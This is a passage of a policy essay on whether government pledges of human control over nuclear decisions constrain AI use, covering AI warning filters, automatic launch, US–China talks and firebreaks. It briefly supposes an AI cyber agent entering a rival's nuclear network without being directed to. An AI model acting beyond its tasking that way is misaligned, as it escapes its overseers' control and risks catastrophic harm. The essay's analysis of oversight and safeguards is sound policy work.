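| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
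| United States, China | November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement |
| United States | Defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Law, worded as a statement of policy |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports control over "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Policy statement |
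| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Policy statement |
| UN General Assembly | December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Resolution, not binding |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Policy statement |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Report to the NPT conference, not binding |
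| United States | May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use | Report to the NPT conference, not binding |

France's report to the 2026 conference repeated the commitment of August 2022. The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea uses almost the same words, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed it. On paper, Pakistan has therefore accepted a broader principle than India or China. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

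In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI, and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, since two states could agree to the same wording and give their software very different amounts of autonomy, but Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no clearer.

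### Software that filters warnings

All these pledges seem to rule out letting a computer decide on its own to start a nuclear war. They are much less clear about an AI system that filters warning data. In the earlier eight-minute example, software passed along forty reports but not the one about a routine shift change, so the president decided without some of the evidence against a major attack.

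The promise that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The president made that decision, so the United States would have kept the promise. The clause in section 1638 would not forbid the filter either, because it concerns how people carry out the president's decisions. China's white paper would forbid the filter only if China counts a filter as a weapon system.

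The 2022 wording covers "informing" as well as "executing", and choosing which reports officers see surely informs the decision. Leaving out evidence against an attack also seems critical to it. But the commitment is to "human control and involvement", and a government could argue that the officers who read the forty reports provide both. That reading would permit almost any filter. A stricter reading would require someone to check what the filter rejected. If it rejected 4,000 reports and an officer had time to read 50 of them at random, the chance of finding the one about the shift change would be about 1 per cent, so the stricter reading may rule out using a filter in a crisis at all.

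The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a decision. The new wording could be stricter, because it has no exception for actions that aren't critical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough. There is no evidence that the administration meant to change the policy.

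The longer 2022 wording also matters for automated launch. If a leader switched on a system that fires by itself when it detects an attack, the government could claim under the 2024 wording that a human had made the decision by switching it on. The 2022 wording also requires people to be involved in carrying out the decision. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose for the United States would be hard to reconcile with that requirement or with section 1638.

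### Whether anyone would notice a breach

A promise restrains a government more if it forbids something specific, if others could detect a breach, and if a breach would have bad consequences for that government. The table applies these tests to the pledges. The last two columns are judgements about what would probably happen.

| Pledge | What it clearly forbids | Who might detect a breach | Likely cost |
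|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Taking control away from political leaders | Insiders | Trouble in Parliament |
| United States, Britain, France, 2022 | Launch without people, and probably an unsupervised filter | Insiders and perhaps allied officials | Lost trust among allies |
| United States and China, 2024 | A machine deciding on nuclear use | Insiders and spies | The other side may drop its promise |
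| Section 1638 | Carrying out the president's order without human action | Congress, in secret briefings | Hearings or lost funding |
| China, 2025 | Weapons outside human control | Insiders and spies | Embarrassment |
| India and Pakistan | A machine deciding on nuclear use | Insiders and spies | Embarrassment |
| Russia, 2026 | Little except fully automatic use | Insiders and spies | Very small |
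| United States, 2026 | Informing or executing a decision with no people involved | Insiders and Congress | Hearings, and lost trust among allies |
| UN resolution | Command systems without human oversight | Anyone, but only if states report on themselves | Criticism from other states |

Section 1638 is the strongest of these pledges because Congress has staff with security clearances and controls the money. But the clause says only that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human control, so officials could argue that a particular use of AI doesn't compromise it.

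The main difficulty with an AI warning filter is detecting it. The filter has no visible effect until a crisis, and perhaps not even then. A spy might learn that it existed, but would also need to know how officers used it. The government that employed the spy might then keep his findings secret to protect him.

By far the worst result of breaking a pledge of human control would be a mistaken nuclear launch, which governments already have every reason to avoid. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that leaders generally want to keep their options open in a war, and that armed forces test important systems strictly. Most governments may therefore keep their promises about launch decisions because they never wanted to break them. But promises kept for this reason are likely to fail when a government fears for its arsenal and sees automation as a way to save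 it.

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. In it, member states demand human control and oversight of the whole command system until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They urge nuclear states to publish policies saying that their command systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they put these policies into practice.

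The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

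The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution even though its preamble mentions their own pledges, in the Biden–Xi statement and the French and British commitment on "informing and executing". *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, summarizes the objections. The three governments complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan said the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how states run those systems and disclose information about them.

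These reasons have some substance. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have covered more of how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and did not address the specific features of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt, by contrast, complained that Mexico, which led the drafting, had made the text much less ambitious to win over nuclear states that then rejected it anyway.

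The American vote also fits a broader dislike of international rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime", although it had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The votes show that the nuclear states don't want others to define what human control requires. They are therefore weak evidence of whether these states intend to keep humans in control.

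The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Assembly voted again. In November a UN conference on autonomous weapons agreed only to hold more talks over the next two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear states stayed away from the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

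### From Biden and Xi to Shenzhen

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the United Nations. Before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026).

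The two governments then described the summit differently. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China was less specific, saying the countries could continue their dialogue on AI, prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control.

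Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they issued their joint declaration with Putin. Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff (2026) reports this as a settled agreement, but Bessent is its only source for the military part. Global Times (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Its report mentions neither a military commitment nor nuclear weapons.

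Bessent may have described a private understanding that China chose not to publicize, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound firmer than it was. It is unconfirmed whether Washington has published an official text, whether officials held the exchange promised for November separately from the leaders' meeting, or whether the incident channel is working.

If Bessent was exactly right, the new understanding would be broader than the one from 2024 but also weaker. It would cover all military decisions instead of only nuclear ones, but people would be "involved" in those decisions rather than in control of them. Bessent also spoke of decisions "that SI makes", as though the machine decides and a person takes part. Nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action, but filtering warning data probably would not.

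### Agreements without enforcement

War on the Rocks argues that the September arrangements should count as confidence-building measures, since they limit nothing and nobody can verify or enforce them. Such measures can still work if both sides want to avoid the same accident.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the 1967 war, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet leaders could check this explanation by watching where the aircraft went.

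The hotline later had other uses. A 1987 agreement set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both countries, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centers' role to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Adding a channel for AI incidents would therefore be a fairly small change.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed harassment and occasional collisions between American and Soviet warships. The navies agreed, among other things, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and their officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement meets all three of the earlier tests without any enforcement. It forbids particular acts, the other crew can see a breach, and a captain who aims guns at another ship may later have the same done to his own.

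Nobody outside a state can see whether it has broken a promise about its warning software, and the other side has no sensible way to respond in kind. If China learned that American officers relied on opaque software to filter warnings, it would gain nothing by adopting worse software itself.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the naval incidents agreement, which would give armed forces a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. This could work well for drone boats and aircraft, because crews can see when one comes too close or ignores a signal, but it would help less with software inside a command post. The two countries already discuss incidents at sea and could start there.

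States can also abandon these measures easily. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But according to War on the Rocks, departing from established practice can itself be a warning. If a state that has answered every monthly test call stops answering, its rival learns that something has changed.

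### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

Before the September summit, two participants in a long-running US–China dialogue published more specific proposals, which neither government has publicly endorsed. According to The Straits Times, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and protecting energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

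Sisson's rule is clearer than most of the pledges, but it would still allow a person to order such an attack. It also addresses only who starts an operation, and the greater danger may be an AI agent that a person started for another purpose and that then entered a nuclear network without being directed to.

The rule would also make it more damaging for a government to blame its software, because admitting that an agent acted alone would mean admitting a broken promise. This would discourage false excuses, but it might also make a government whose agent really did act alone slower to say so, just when speed mattered most. The two countries could reduce that problem by agreeing that prompt notification and shutting down the agent would count in the offender's favour.

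A shared definition would answer part of Russia's objection. Jiang wants one so that the two countries cannot use identical language to justify different amounts of autonomy. To be useful for warning data, it would have to describe what people do. It might require an officer to see the original readings from two kinds of sensor, have the authority to reject the software's conclusion, and record the reasons for accepting it. China could not verify that American officers did this, but the officers would know what their own government required of them, which they cannot learn from the phrase "human in the loop".

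The main doubt about a hotline is whether anyone would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Such a hotline would be useless in an exchange of cyberattacks lasting minutes.

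One of the messages Jiang suggests, that an incident is still under investigation, offers a partial solution. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government has half an hour to reassure its rival. It has a 50 per cent chance of working out in time that its own agent was responsible, a 40 per cent chance of getting permission to say so, and a 90 per cent chance that the rival answers. A full explanation therefore has only an 18 per cent chance of arriving in time. If duty officers already had permission to say that the incident was under investigation, they might manage to send that message 95 per cent of the time, and it would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting through. The shorter message says much less, but it could give the government more time to provide the full explanation.

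The two countries would also have to decide who runs the line. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it, and the Treasury secretary has done much of the public talking so far. A channel between finance officials would be of little use to a military commander during a network failure.

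### Firebreaks

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but not enough. He wants a formal, ideally binding commitment from the nuclear states, as well as technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

One firebreak could be a one-way data link that lets analysis software read from the warning system but prevents it from sending commands to the weapons. Another could be a launch circuit that stays disconnected until two people turn keys. A third could block military cyber agents from entering networks linked to a rival's nuclear forces.

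The first two don't depend on trust, because they make a state safer from its own mistakes even if its rival installs nothing. The United States and Russia could discuss the designs without showing each other the finished systems. The third is harder because a state has to know which networks are nuclear to keep its agents out of them, and its rival may not want to provide a list that would also be a list of targets. The rival could identify only a few of the most sensitive networks, but an agent might then treat the rest as permitted targets.

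Firebreaks also don't solve the problem of filtered warnings. A one-way link prevents software from launching a missile but still lets it send misleading information to a person who can. Kimball's other suggestions address this more directly. He wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders time to discover what a filter had missed. He also wants states to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

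### False comfort

Critics could argue that promises nobody can verify are worse than no promises, because governments may come to rely on them. Suppose a state is considering disabling a rival's satellites, and each attack carries a 1 per cent risk that the rival mistakenly launches nuclear weapons. The rival promises human control, which makes its officers more careful and halves the risk per attack to 0.5 per cent. If the promise also makes the first state feel safe enough to attack three times instead of once, the total risk rises to about 1.5 per cent.

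A promise of human control would do harm here only if it changed behaviour more than it reduced the danger, and there is little sign of this so far. The United States still spends heavily on watching Russian and Chinese forces, and its officials seem to expect the worst of both. False comfort is more likely within the government that makes the promise. Having announced a human in the loop, it may stop asking whether that person has the time and evidence to disagree with the software, or whether automation bias will lead them to accept whatever it reports.

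Pledges can also help officials who want to ask that question. An American officer who objects to an untested warning filter can point to section 1638 and to the government's report of May 2026, and a congressional committee can demand to know how the filter meets them. Officers in Russia and China have less chance of getting an answer. Foreign governments are safest if they treat a rival's promise as some evidence of its intentions, but plan for a crisis as though the rival's officers might trust the software anyway.
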